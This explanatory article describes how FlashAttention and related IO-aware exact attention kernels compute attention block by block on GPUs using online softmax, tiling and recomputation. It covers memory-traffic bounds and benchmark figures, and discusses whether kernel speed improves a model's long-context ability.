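# FlashAttention and Other IO-Aware Exact Attention Kernels: How They Work and Whether Their Speed Improves Long-Context Ability

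## What attention computes and why GPUs spend time waiting for memory

*FlashAttention* (2022), by Dao, Fu and colleagues, introduced a method of the same name for computing attention on graphics processors (GPUs). A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, uses attention to combine information from different places in a text. FlashAttention returns the same result as the textbook formula, up to rounding, but moves far less data between the GPU's large, slow main memory and the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units. Engineers call such methods IO-aware (input/output-aware) because their designers consider memory reads and writes as well as arithmetic.

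Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, so much of the interest in these methods comes from people who want models to handle longer inputs. In *FlashAttention-4*, which describes a successor for newer GPUs, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues mention reasoning over many documents, modelling entire codebases and processing high-resolution video. A faster attention program reduces the time needed to process such inputs, but it is much less clear whether it also makes models better at using them. The answer depends on some details of the attention formula and the hardware.

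### From tokens to a weighted average

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. One token's query and another token's key together determine how strongly the first token draws on the second, and the second token's value is the content it draws.

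For a sequence of N tokens, stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V. Each matrix has N rows and d columns, where d, the head dimension, is typically 64, 128 or 256. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the work that introduced the transformer, defined attention by a formula that splits into three steps:

S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

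O = PV

S is the N by N score matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i with key j, divided by √d. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials in that row. For example, a row with the scores 2, 1 and 0 becomes 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each row of the output O is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the corresponding row of softmax weights. Most of the difficulty in making attention fast comes from the softmax sum, because no weight is final until the program has processed every score in its row.

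Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d to keep the scores from growing with d. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 128, a typical score would be around 11 in size. The exponentials of such scores differ so much that one token gets nearly all the weight and the gradients used in training almost vanish. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

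A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. Before the softmax, it sets the entries of S that pair a token with a later one to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. This causal mask leaves N(N+1)/2 permitted pairs, about half the table. Here, attention is exact if it scores every permitted pair.

A layer also runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with d = 64, because a single head would average together patterns that separate heads can keep apart.

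### The cost in arithmetic and in storage

Computing S takes N² dot products, each with d multiplications and d additions, for 2N²d operations. Multiplying P by V takes the same number, so the total is about 4N²d per head. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* gives the same total. The softmax adds only a few operations per score. A kernel that skips the masked half of the table saves nearly half of the total. With d = 128, a sequence of 4,096 tokens needs 8.6 billion operations per head. A sequence of 131,072 tokens is 32 times as long and needs 1,024 times as many operations, or 8.8 trillion.

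Storage grows just as steeply if a program keeps the whole score matrix. At 131,072 tokens, the matrix for one head of one layer has 17.2 billion entries, which take up about 34 GB as 16-bit numbers. The query matrix for the same head takes up 34 MB. A layer with 32 heads would need 1.1 TB to hold all its scores at once, while the largest version of the A100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that Dao and colleagues used, has 80 GB.

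This mattered little in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues noted that attention needs less arithmetic than the recurrent layers it replaced if the sequence has fewer tokens than the token vector has dimensions. Sentences in machine translation were usually that short. Even at present lengths, attention's share of the arithmetic is smaller than many people assume. The rest of a transformer multiplies each token's vector by large weight matrices, and that work grows only in proportion to N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of attention arithmetic to this other work as N/8D for a transformer of typical proportions, where D is the width of the token vector. With D = 8,192, the two are equal at 65,536 tokens, while at 4,096 tokens attention needs only a sixteenth as much arithmetic as the other work.

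Data movement, unlike the operation count, can explain why attention was already a bottleneck at a few thousand tokens, or even at one thousand.

### Fast arithmetic and slow memory

Most of a GPU's data sits in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. According to Dao and colleagues, the A100 has 40 to 80 GB of it and can read or write 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second. The arithmetic happens in 108 processors on the chip, each with 192 KB of on-chip memory (SRAM). Together, the processors have about 20 MB of SRAM, which delivers an estimated 19 TB per second. SRAM is therefore roughly ten times as fast as HBM, but a few thousand times smaller. At 131,072 tokens, one row of the score matrix takes 262 KB, which is more than one processor's SRAM can hold. According to NVIDIA, the A100 also has 40 MB of cache between HBM and SRAM, which the hardware manages automatically.

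A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU as one unit. It loads its inputs from HBM, computes, and writes its outputs back to HBM, where the next kernel reads them. Data transfer and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the kernel takes. The kernel is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the data transfer does.

To tell which case applies, divide the number of operations by the number of bytes that the kernel moves to and from HBM. This ratio is the arithmetic intensity. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a chapter of a guide to GPU programming, gives the standard rule, known as the roofline model:

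attainable speed ≤ min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two limits meet at the ridge point, which is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100 gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which only the tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices, can reach. The ridge point is 156 operations per byte at 2.0 TB per second and above 200 at 1.5 TB per second. For the much newer B200, MLC calculates about 250 from rounded figures. The tensor cores are idle part of the time unless the chip does roughly 200 operations per byte it fetches.

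Large matrix multiplications easily exceed that threshold. Multiplying two square matrices of side 4,096 in 16-bit numbers allows, in the ideal case, about 1,400 operations per byte, because each number is used in thousands of products. A softmax does only around one operation per byte, because it reads a number, does a handful of operations on it and writes a number back.

### The standard implementation step by step

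A plain implementation of attention runs one kernel for each of the three formulas. The table shows this for one head with N = 4,096 and d = 128 on an A100, without a mask, assuming a bandwidth of 2.0 TB per second and the full 312 trillion operations per second. The "reads" and "writes" columns list the matrices that each kernel moves between HBM and the chip.

| Kernel | Reads from HBM | Writes to HBM | Data moved | Time to move it | Time for matrix arithmetic |
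|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = QKᵀ/√d | Q, K | S | 35.7 MB | 18 µs | 14 µs |
| P = softmax(S) | S | P | 67.1 MB | 34 µs | none |
| O = PV | P, V | O | 35.7 MB | 18 µs | 14 µs |

The GPU writes the N² numbers in S to memory and reads them back, then does the same with P. These four transfers account for about 134 of the 138 MB moved. The inputs and output, the only data needed outside the operation, account for the other 4 MB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the same case and gets an intensity of 62 operations per byte, 40% of the A100's ridge point. At that intensity, the tensor cores would be idle at least 60% of the time, even with flawless code for each kernel.

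The two matrix multiplications are also memory-bound because of their shape, even though large multiplications usually are not. Each score takes 2d operations to compute and two bytes to write, so the first kernel cannot exceed d operations per byte, here 128. For all three kernels together, the limit is d/2. Longer sequences do not raise these limits, because memory traffic and arithmetic both grow with N².

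Real implementations do worse than the table suggests because masking and dropout (the random zeroing of some weights during training) can each add passes over the N by N matrix. Dao and colleagues measured standard attention on an A100 with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, an early language model: 1,024 tokens, 16 heads and 64 sequences at a time. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes gradients for training, together moved 40.3 GB and took 41.7 milliseconds. Moving that much data takes 20 to 27 milliseconds at the A100's bandwidth, while the matrix arithmetic would take less than 3 milliseconds at the peak rate.

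Engineers usually speed up a memory-bound sequence of operations with kernel fusion, which merges several kernels into one so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of being written to HBM. They had already fused the mask with the softmax before 2022. Fusing all of attention is harder because the softmax needs a complete row before it can finish any weight, and long rows do not fit on the chip. In training, the backward pass also normally needs S and P again, so even a fused kernel would have to write them to HBM. FlashAttention solves the first problem by processing each row in blocks, and the second by recalculating the scores during the backward pass.

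If a kernel could read Q, K and V once and write O once, the traffic in the example would fall from 138 MB to 4 MB, and the intensity would rise to 2,048 operations per byte, 13 times the ridge point. A real kernel falls short of this best case because on-chip memory is too small to hold all the keys and values of a long sequence, and some inputs have to be read more than once. But it can reread a good deal before memory becomes the limit again.

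### Prefill and decode

The description so far covers attention over many tokens at once, as in training and prefill, the stage in which a model processes the whole prompt. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, but it has to read the entire cache for each new token.

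Decode is memory-bound because of the time spent reading the cache, which is a different reason from the one in the table. A new token has only one query, so its scores form a single row and there is no N by N matrix to keep out of HBM. A server can fetch the model's weights once and use them for every conversation in a batch, but each conversation has its own keys and values, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains, so a bigger batch does not reduce the amount of cache read per conversation.

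### Growth rates and constant factors

FlashAttention, which people sometimes describe as making attention linear, makes memory use linear in the sequence length N but leaves computation time quadratic. Dao and colleagues prove that their algorithm performs on the order of N²d operations, like standard attention, while the memory it needs beyond its inputs and output grows only with N. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, also lists linear memory and quadratic arithmetic for the later versions, and adds that their HBM traffic, though much reduced, is still quadratic.

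The speed advantage is a constant factor. Suppose one kernel takes 1 second for the attention in a prompt of 32,000 tokens. At 64,000 it takes 4 seconds and at 128,000 it takes 16. A kernel four times as fast takes a quarter of a second, then 1 second, then 4. Every entry is smaller, and doubling the prompt still quadruples the time. (On real hardware the quadrupling appears only at long lengths, NVIDIA notes, because fixed overheads dominate short runs.)

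A run fails when its score matrix does not fit in memory, so making memory use linear in sequence length removed a hard limit on that length. When the arithmetic takes four times as long, the run can still finish, but it costs more and someone has to decide whether it is worth it. The constant-factor speedup lowered that cost, which still grows with the square of the length.

### Accepting a long input and using it

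The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models typically accept about 256,000 tokens or more, and that an operator can lower this limit when configuring the server. A model's effective context length is the input length up to which it keeps a stated accuracy on a stated task. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stresses that the same model can have several effective lengths, because it may find a sentence in a long document more easily than it can reason across the whole document. In *RULER* (2024), an early benchmark that compared claimed and effective lengths, one model with a claimed length of a million tokens had an effective length of fewer than 4,000.

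Two of Verma's tests on open-weight Qwen3 models show the difference between a model's ability to use a long context and a server's capacity to hold it. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted 28,000 tokens but got only 10 of 30 answers right on a task that involved tracking variables through the text, and more memory would not have improved its answers. The 32-billion-parameter model got all 30 right once it had enough memory. Its first launch had failed because, under the initial settings, the server had room for the keys and values of only about 12,000 tokens.

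Verma therefore sets four separate requirements for a target length: the system must accept the input, hold it in memory, score well enough on the task, and respond at a tolerable speed and cost. Exact attention kernels affect memory, speed and cost. They cannot directly change the task score, because they compute the same O from the same weights and input, apart from rounding. They can improve long-context ability only indirectly, by making it practical to train models on longer sequences or to give them more text when they run. Dao and colleagues made the argument about training in their first abstract, crediting longer context with "higher quality models". That argument depends on how much extra length a given speedup allows and how much better models become with it, and each has to be established separately.

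## Computing exact attention block by block

FlashAttention keeps the score matrix out of HBM by cutting Q, K and V into tiles, blocks of rows small enough to fit in on-chip memory. It computes the scores for one tile of queries and one tile of keys, uses them, and then discards them. The hard part is computing the exact softmax when the scores are only available one tile at a time.

### Why softmax seems to need a whole row

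Cutting up the queries causes no trouble, because each row of the output depends on only one query. The keys and values are harder. Take one query whose scores against the N keys are s_1 to s_N, and let v_j be the value vector of token j. The query's output is

o = Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j)

where both sums run over all N tokens. A program that has seen half the keys can work out half of the numerator. If it divides by the sum it has so far, however, it uses the "wrong denominator", as Dao (2026), in *Optimizing Attention for Modern Hardware*, a lecture by FlashAttention's first author, puts it.

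In 32-bit floating point and the 16-bit format bfloat16, the exponential of any score of about 89 or more overflows to infinity, as Rabe and Staats (2021) point out in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. Software avoids the overflow by subtracting the largest score in the row, m, from every score before taking exponentials. This does not change the output, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, e^(−m). But the program now needs m before it can compute the first exponential, and m may be the last score in the row.

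The usual procedure therefore goes through the row three times: to find the maximum, to add up the exponentials, and to divide. Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, showed how to find the maximum and the sum in a single pass. Their method, online softmax, computes the running sum using the largest score so far and corrects it whenever a larger score appears.

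### A running maximum, sum and output

A program that has to output every softmax weight still needs another pass over the scores once it knows the final sum. But attention only has to output the weighted average of the values, so the program can add up weighted values as it goes and divide by the final sum at the end.

For each query, it keeps three quantities:

- m, the largest score so far
- l, the sum of e^(s_j − m) over the keys so far
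- u, the sum of e^(s_j − m) v_j over the keys so far, which is the output before division

At the start, m is minus infinity and l and u are zero. When the next block of keys and values arrives, the program computes the block's scores and updates all three, with the sums here running over the new block only:

m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the block)

l_new = e^(m_old − m_new) l_old + Σ e^(s_j − m_new)

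u_new = e^(m_old − m_new) u_old + Σ e^(s_j − m_new) v_j

After the last block, the output is o = u/l.

The factor e^(m_old − m_new) corrects for having used a provisional maximum. If the new block contains a larger score, the factor is below 1 and shrinks the old sums. Otherwise, it is 1 and leaves them unchanged.

The result is exact because every update keeps the sums l and u correct. Each old term in l is e^(s_j − m_old), and multiplying it by e^(m_old − m_new) gives e^(s_j − m_new), the term the program would have computed if it had used the new maximum from the start. Adding the new block's terms therefore gives the correct sum over all keys so far. The same holds for u, where each term is also multiplied by v_j. Since both sums are correct after the first block, they are also correct after the last. Dividing u by l then cancels their common factor of e^(−m) and gives the original formula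 for o.

The argument does not depend on reading the keys from left to right. Suppose two processors handle separate groups of keys, A and B, and each ends up with its own m, l and u. The combined quantities are

m = max(m_A, m_B)

l = e^(m_A − m) l_A + e^(m_B − m) l_B

u = e^(m_A − m) u_A + e^(m_B − m) u_B

and they equal what one processor would have found by going through both groups. Milakov and Gimelshein defined this merging operation for the maximum and the sum, and noted that it is associative and commutative. A program can thus merge any number of blocks in any order. Kernels that generate text from a long context rely on this to spread a single row over many processors.

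Subtracting the running maximum keeps the numbers in range. The largest term in l is always e^0 = 1, so l stays between 1 and the number of keys so far. Subtracting any other number from all the scores would be just as exact, since it would cancel in the same way. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed shift in a kernel for recent NVIDIA GPUs, which removes the repeated corrections. Its version for causal masks takes the shift from the first block and needs a safeguard for cases where that shift doesn't work.

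### A worked example

In this example, one query attends to four keys split into two blocks. The first block has scores of 1 and 3, with values of 10 and 20. The second has scores of 2 and 5, with values of 30 and 40. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

In the first block the largest score is 3, so

l = e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 0.13534 + 1 = 1.13534

u = 0.13534 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35335

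The second block raises the maximum to 5. The program multiplies both old sums by e^(3−5) = 0.13534 and adds the new terms, which use e^(2−5) = 0.04979 and e^(5−5) = 1:

l = 0.15365 + 0.04979 + 1 = 1.20344

u = 2.88986 + 0.04979 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 44.38347

| | m | l | u | u/l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −∞ | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| After scores 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.13534 | 21.35335 | 18.81 |
| After scores 2 and 5 | 5 | 1.20344 | 44.38347 | 36.88 |

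The direct method takes the exponentials of all four scores at once, giving 2.72, 20.09, 7.39 and 148.41, which add up to 178.61. The weighted sum of the values is 6,587.09, and dividing it by 178.61 gives 36.88 again.

The intermediate value, 18.81, is the exact attention output for a sequence containing only the first two keys. The second block alone would give 39.53. A plain average of the two outputs, 29.17, would be much too low, because the second block contains the score of 5 and should get 87% of the weight. The program can compute this weight because it keeps m and l for each block as well as the output.

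### The forward pass of 2022

In the original FlashAttention kernel, Dao and colleagues applied this update to a whole tile of queries at a time. Q, K and V start out in HBM, and M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the tile sizes. A tile of keys or values has B_c = M/4d rows, rounded up. A tile of queries has the same number of rows or d rows, whichever is smaller; call this B_r.
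2. In HBM, fill the output O with zeros, and set l = 0 and m = −∞ for every query.
3. Cut K and V into N/B_c tiles and Q into N/B_r tiles, rounding up. Cut O, l and m in the same way as Q.
4. Start the outer loop, which goes through the key tiles. Load K_j and V_j into on-chip memory.
5. Start the inner loop, which goes through the query tiles. Load Q_i together with its output so far, O_i, and its running statistics l_i and m_i.
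6. On the chip, compute the block of scores S_ij = Q_i K_jᵀ/√d.
7. Still on the chip, find the largest score in each row of the block, m_b, the exponentials P_b = e^(S_ij − m_b), and their row sums, l_b.
8. Merge m_b and l_b with m_i and l_i by the rule above to get m_new and l_new.
9. Write the updated output to HBM: O_i ← (l_i e^(m_i − m_new) O_i + e^(m_b − m_new) P_b V_j) / l_new.
10. Write m_new and l_new to HBM in place of m_i and l_i, and go on to the next query tile. After the last one, go on to the next key tile.

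Step 9 looks different from the update for u because this version divides by the sum after every block. Multiplying O_i by the old l_i undoes the previous division, and dividing by l_new applies the current one. For the query in the worked example, HBM would hold 18.81 after the first pass of the outer loop and 36.88 after the second. After j passes, O is the exact attention output for the first j key tiles, so after the last pass it is the output for all of them. Dao and colleagues base their proof on this property.

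The tile sizes depend on what must be on the chip at the same time. With M/4d rows of d numbers each, a key tile and a value tile each take up a quarter of the on-chip memory. Limiting the query tile to d rows keeps the block of scores to about a quarter as well. On an A100, one processor's 192 KB holds 98,304 16-bit numbers, so with d = 128 the formula gives 192 rows for keys and 128 for queries. A sequence of 4,096 tokens then has 22 key tiles and 32 query tiles, and the inner loop runs 704 times. The key, value, query, output and score blocks would need about 208 KB together, so the formula is a guide to the tiles' proportions but does not guarantee that they fit. In practice, engineers tune the sizes by hand. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) typically used tiles of 64 or 128 rows, because larger ones either slowed the kernel down or did not fit.

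Only O, l and m go back to HBM. The blocks of scores and exponentials stay on the chip until the next block overwrites them, so the extra memory grows with N rather than N². All ten steps run inside one kernel, which can also apply a mask or dropout to each block of scores.

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the code, and GPU code is easy to get wrong. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that derives a formula for each output number from a kernel's assembly code and decides whether it equals the formula from a plain implementation. The checker confirmed that attention kernels built with the techniques of FlashAttention and FlashAttention-2 compute standard attention for 16 queries and 512 keys with d = 64, taking under three minutes per kernel. This result holds for real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic,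 the outputs of optimised kernels almost never match bit for bit, because the kernels add the same terms in a different order.

### Why the loops changed places

The 2022 algorithm holds one key tile on the chip at a time and runs through all the queries, so it must load and rewrite every query tile's unfinished output once per key tile. FlashAttention-2 puts the queries in the outer loop. It loads a query tile, runs through all the keys and values, and keeps m, l and the unfinished output on the chip until the output tile is complete, then writes that tile to HBM once. Dao credits this loop order to Phil Tillet, who had used it in an attention kernel written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs.

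The new order also keeps more of the GPU busy. The 2022 kernel assigned each head of each sequence to one processor. With at least 80 or so head-sequence pairs, this occupied most of the A100's 108 processors. But long sequences take up so much memory that people usually train on only a few at a time, and a single sequence with 16 heads would have occupied just 16 processors. With queries in the outer loop, the query tiles are independent, so different processors can work on them at once. If that sequence has 16,384 tokens and each tile has 128 rows, there are 128 tiles per head, or 2,048 separate jobs across the 16 heads.

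FlashAttention-2 also divides by l only at the end, as in the update for u. The saving matters, even though the divisions are few compared with the operations in the matrix products, because the A100 can do only 19.5 trillion operations per second in other 32-bit arithmetic, a sixteenth of its peak rate for matrix products. (The pseudocode in Dao's paper misprints the correction factor e^(m_old − m_new) as its inverse.)

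Dividing attention into blocks also reduces the computation needed for causal masking. The kernel skips any block whose keys all come after its queries, and applies no mask to a block whose keys all come before them. With square blocks, only the diagonal block in each row of blocks needs an entry-by-entry mask. Driscoll and colleagues verified that skipping blocks gives the same result as masking every entry.

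### The backward pass

Training requires the gradient of the loss, the number that measures the model's error, with respect to every input of the attention layer. Write dX for the gradient with respect to a matrix X. The backward pass receives dO from the later layers and has to produce dQ, dK and dV. The chain rule gives

dV = Pᵀ dO

dP = dO Vᵀ

dS_ij = P_ij (dP_ij − D_i), where D_i = Σ_j P_ij dP_ij

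dQ = dS K / √d

dK = dSᵀ Q / √d

The formula for dS comes from differentiating the softmax. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers the other weights in the row, and the term D_i accounts for that decrease.

Two things in these formulas seem to require complete rows. One of them is D_i, which is a sum over all N keys. Dao and colleagues removed this sum with a short piece of algebra. Since dP_ij is the dot product of dO_i and v_j,

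D_i = Σ_j P_ij (dO_i · v_j) = dO_i · Σ_j P_ij v_j = dO_i · O_i

D_i, a sum over N keys, can be computed as a dot product of two d-component vectors that are already in memory. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) describes a case in which using the sum instead stopped rounding errors from making a training run fail.

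The other is P itself, which the standard implementation saves during the forward pass. FlashAttention saves the output O and the normalising statistics of each row. The 2022 version saved m and l separately. FlashAttention-2 combines them into one number per row, L = m + log l, because that is all the backward pass needs to rebuild any weight:

P_ij = e^(S_ij − L_i)

In the worked example, L = 5 + log 1.20344 = 5.185. The weight of the key with a score of 3 is e^(3 − 5.185) = 0.1125, the same as 20.09/178.61. This calculation requires no running maximum or corrections because L already contains the final sum. For a sequence of 131,072 tokens, L takes about half a megabyte per head in 32-bit numbers, compared with 34 GB for P in 16-bit numbers.

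In the same example, if the loss is the output itself, dO is 1, dP_j is the value v_j and D is 36.88. The gradients for the four scores are −0.41, −1.90, −0.28 and 2.59. Only the last token has a value above the weighted average of 36.88, so it is the only token whose higher score would raise the output. The four gradients add up to zero because adding the same amount to every score does not change the output.

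The kernel computes D for all rows first. Then it goes through the key tiles in an outer loop and the query tiles in an inner loop, and does five matrix products for each pair of tiles:

1. S_ij = Q_i K_jᵀ/√d, from which it rebuilds P_ij using L_i
2. dV_j ← dV_j + P_ijᵀ dO_i
3. dP_ij = dO_i V_jᵀ, from which it gets dS_ij using D_i
4. dQ_i ← dQ_i + dS_ij K_j/√d
5. dK_j ← dK_j + dS_ijᵀ Q_i/√d

In the backward pass, FlashAttention-2 kept the keys in the outer loop, although it had moved them to the inner loop in the forward pass. The gradients dK_j and dV_j are sums over the queries, so they can stay on the chip while the inner loop runs. But every key tile also contributes to every dQ_i, and different processors handle different key tiles. The processors therefore add their contributions to dQ_i in HBM with atomic additions, a hardware feature that keeps simultaneous updates from overwriting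 one another.

A kernel can avoid these shared updates by making two passes, one for dK and dV and another for dQ. It then has to compute S and dP twice, which takes seven matrix products instead of five. *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs* (2025) reports that the attention example in the Triton tutorial uses two passes, and it uses the five-product version in its own tests instead because the tutorial's version does unnecessary work.

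Dropout would normally require storing an N by N matrix, since the backward pass must drop the same attention weights as the forward pass. FlashAttention instead saves the state of the random number generator and uses it to generate the same random choices in the backward pass.

### Why more arithmetic can take less time

FlashAttention's forward pass takes two matrix products and its backward pass takes five, or 2.5 times as much matrix arithmetic. A standard backward pass takes only four because it reads P from memory instead of recomputing S. Dao and colleagues reported that FlashAttention used 13% more operations than standard attention over both passes but finished in about a sixth of the time.

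The A100 figures from the previous section help explain this. For one head with 4,096 tokens and d = 128, writing P to HBM in the forward pass and reading it back once takes 34 microseconds at full bandwidth. Recomputing S takes 14 microseconds at the peak rate, plus some time for the exponentials. The standard backward pass also writes dP and dS to HBM and reads them back, while FlashAttention keeps both on the chip.

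Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with the standard implementation and with FMHA, an NVIDIA kernel for sequences of up to 512 tokens. FMHA already fused the steps of attention into one kernel but stored P for the backward pass. At 512 tokens, FlashAttention's forward pass took 0.81 milliseconds against FMHA's 1.14 because it did not write P, but its backward pass took 2.00 milliseconds against 1.81 because it had to compute the scores again. Overall, FlashAttention was 5% faster at 512 tokens and 4% slower at 128. Most of its large gain over standard attention therefore comes from keeping intermediate results on the chip rather than from recomputation itself. Recomputation makes that possible at lengths where storing P would fill the GPU's memory.

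Dao and colleagues describe their method as a selective form of gradient checkpointing, an older way to save memory in training. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) divided a network into segments and stored only the output of each segment. During the backward pass, they ran each segment forward again to recover the results they had discarded. For a network with n layers, this reduces the memory for intermediate results from order n to order √n but requires one extra forward pass. On a 1,000-layer image network, memory use fell from 48 GB to 7 GB.

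Ordinary checkpointing saves memory but takes more time, because it recomputes values instead of storing them. It would not help a standard attention layer much. As Rabe and Staats observe, the program would discard the score matrix after use, but would still have to create the whole matrix in both the forward and backward passes. FlashAttention never creates the whole matrix. Because L and O are already in memory, its backward pass only has to rebuild the weights, and can skip the search for the maximum, the summing of exponentials and the product PV.

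### Where the ideas came from

Milakov and Gimelshein, who worked at NVIDIA, developed online softmax to speed up the last step of a language model, where a softmax turns scores for every word in the vocabulary into probabilities. Their inspiration was a 1962 method for computing a variance in one pass. Online softmax reduced the number of memory accesses from four per element to three, and on an NVIDIA V100 it ran up to 1.3 times as fast as the usual version. They also suggested merging the softmax with the layer before it to reduce memory accesses further, but called this "more challenging". FlashAttention does this for attention, merging the softmax with the product QKᵀ that precedes it.

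In 2021, Rabe and Staats at Google applied the running maximum and sum to attention to correct the common belief that attention needs memory proportional to N². They showed that a program needs to store only u, l and m for a single query, however many keys there are. They later learned that Jang and colleagues had moved the division to the end in 2019 under the name "lazy softmax", but had not discussed how much memory this saves.

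Rabe and Staats tested their program on a TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. At 16,384 tokens, the memory needed beyond inputs and outputs fell from 1 GB to 17 MB, a 59-fold reduction. When the program also computed gradients, the reduction was 32-fold. It could process about a million tokens with one head, while standard attention ran out of memory at 65,536. But at 16,384 tokens it ran about 13% slower than standard attention, and about 35% slower when it also computed gradients, for which it used ordinary checkpointing. Rabe and Staats suggest that standard attention already made balanced use of the TPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth, which left little speed to gain.

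Another reason, according to Dao and colleagues, is that Rabe and Staats reduced peak memory use, while speed depends on how much data moves. A program can move a lot of data through a small buffer. By default, Rabe and Staats' code handles 1,024 queries and 4,096 keys at a time, which makes a block of about 4 million scores. The full matrix has 268 million, but even one block is far too large for the on-chip memory of an A100 processor, so the GPU would still write the scores to HBM and read them back.

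FlashAttention sizes its tiles to fit in on-chip memory and does all the computation on them in one kernel. It also updates a single copy of the output, whereas Rabe and Staats' code keeps a partial output for every block of keys and combines them at the end. For the backward pass, it uses the explicit formulas for D and P instead of automatic checkpointing.

In *FlashAttention 2*, a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Dao said of the earlier work that "a lot of the ideas were already there". Systems engineers knew about tiling and kernel fusion, and machine learning researchers knew how to split the softmax but were mostly not trying to reduce memory traffic. Compilers can fuse simpler operations automatically, but they had trouble with attention because they would have had to discover the rewritten softmax, so people spent months writing the kernels by hand. Dao added that fused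 kernels are also less flexible, because researchers cannot change anything between the query-key product and the softmax from outside the kernel.

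## How much memory traffic exact attention needs

How much memory traffic FlashAttention saves depends on how often it has to reread its inputs. Dao and colleagues proved bounds on this traffic for sequence length N, head dimension d, and on-chip memory that holds M values. When M is between d and Nd, standard attention moves Nd + N² numbers to or from HBM and FlashAttention moves N²d²/M, both up to a constant factor.

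### Counting the transfers

Standard attention moves 4Nd numbers to read the inputs and write the output, and another 4N² in the four transfers of S and P. The 4N² term dominates once N is much larger than d.

The 2022 version of FlashAttention splits the keys into tiles of M/4d rows, which gives 4Nd/M tiles, and passes over all the queries once per tile. Each pass reads Q, reads the unfinished output and writes it back, which moves 3Nd numbers. All the passes together therefore move 12N²d²/M numbers. Reading K and V once adds 2Nd, and the running maxima and sums add a little more.

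Dividing by N² gives the memory traffic per score, which is 4 numbers for standard attention and 12d²/M for FlashAttention. FlashAttention's traffic grows with d² because a larger d lengthens the rows of all four matrices. Longer rows of Q and O mean that each pass moves more data, and longer rows of K and V mean that fewer rows fit on the chip, so the algorithm needs more passes. More on-chip memory (a larger M) reduces the number of passes. Neither figure depends on N, so the relative saving is about the same for all long sequences.

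Dao and colleagues take M to be around 100 KB, which is room for about 50,000 16-bit numbers.

| Head dimension d | d²/M | Keys per tile | Numbers moved per score, FlashAttention (2022) | Numbers moved per score, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.08 | 196 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 128 | 0.33 | 98 | 3.9 | 4 |

With d = 64, FlashAttention moves a quarter as much data as standard attention. With d = 128, the constant factor of 12 cancels nearly all of this advantage, even though d² is a third of M. A kernel that could use all 192 KB of an A100 processor's memory would roughly halve FlashAttention's traffic in both cases. The later loop order, which rereads only K and V, also helps. With tiles of 128 queries, it moves 1 number per score at d = 64 and 2 at d = 128.

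The theorem also assumes only two levels of memory. On an A100, the 40 MB cache between HBM and the processors can supply some of the repeated reads. The keys and values of one head take only 2 MB at 4,096 tokens and d = 128, so actual HBM traffic can be well below these counts.

### The measurements from 2022

Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on the GPT-2 medium workload described earlier, which has 1,024 heads across the batch, each with 1,024 tokens and d = 64. The figures cover the forward and backward passes together.

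| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The traffic figures fit the theory well. The 1,024 score matrices take up 2.1 GB as 16-bit numbers, so the standard version's traffic was equivalent to about 18 transfers of the full set. Reading every input and writing every output once would take 1.6 GB over the two passes, and FlashAttention moved a little under three times that. The published operation counts are harder to reconcile with the dimensions, which imply about 825 billion operations for the six matrix products in the standard version. Only the ratio of the two published counts is safe to use. It is 1.13, close to the 7/6 expected from counting matrix products.

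Memory traffic fell by a factof 9.2, but runtime fell by a factor of only 5.7. An A100 needs 2 to 3 milliseconds to move 4.4 GB at full bandwidth and about 3 milliseconds to do the matrix arithmetic at its peak rate. The kernel took 7.3 milliseconds, which is longer than the two would take one after the other, so memory traffic was no longer its main bottleneck.

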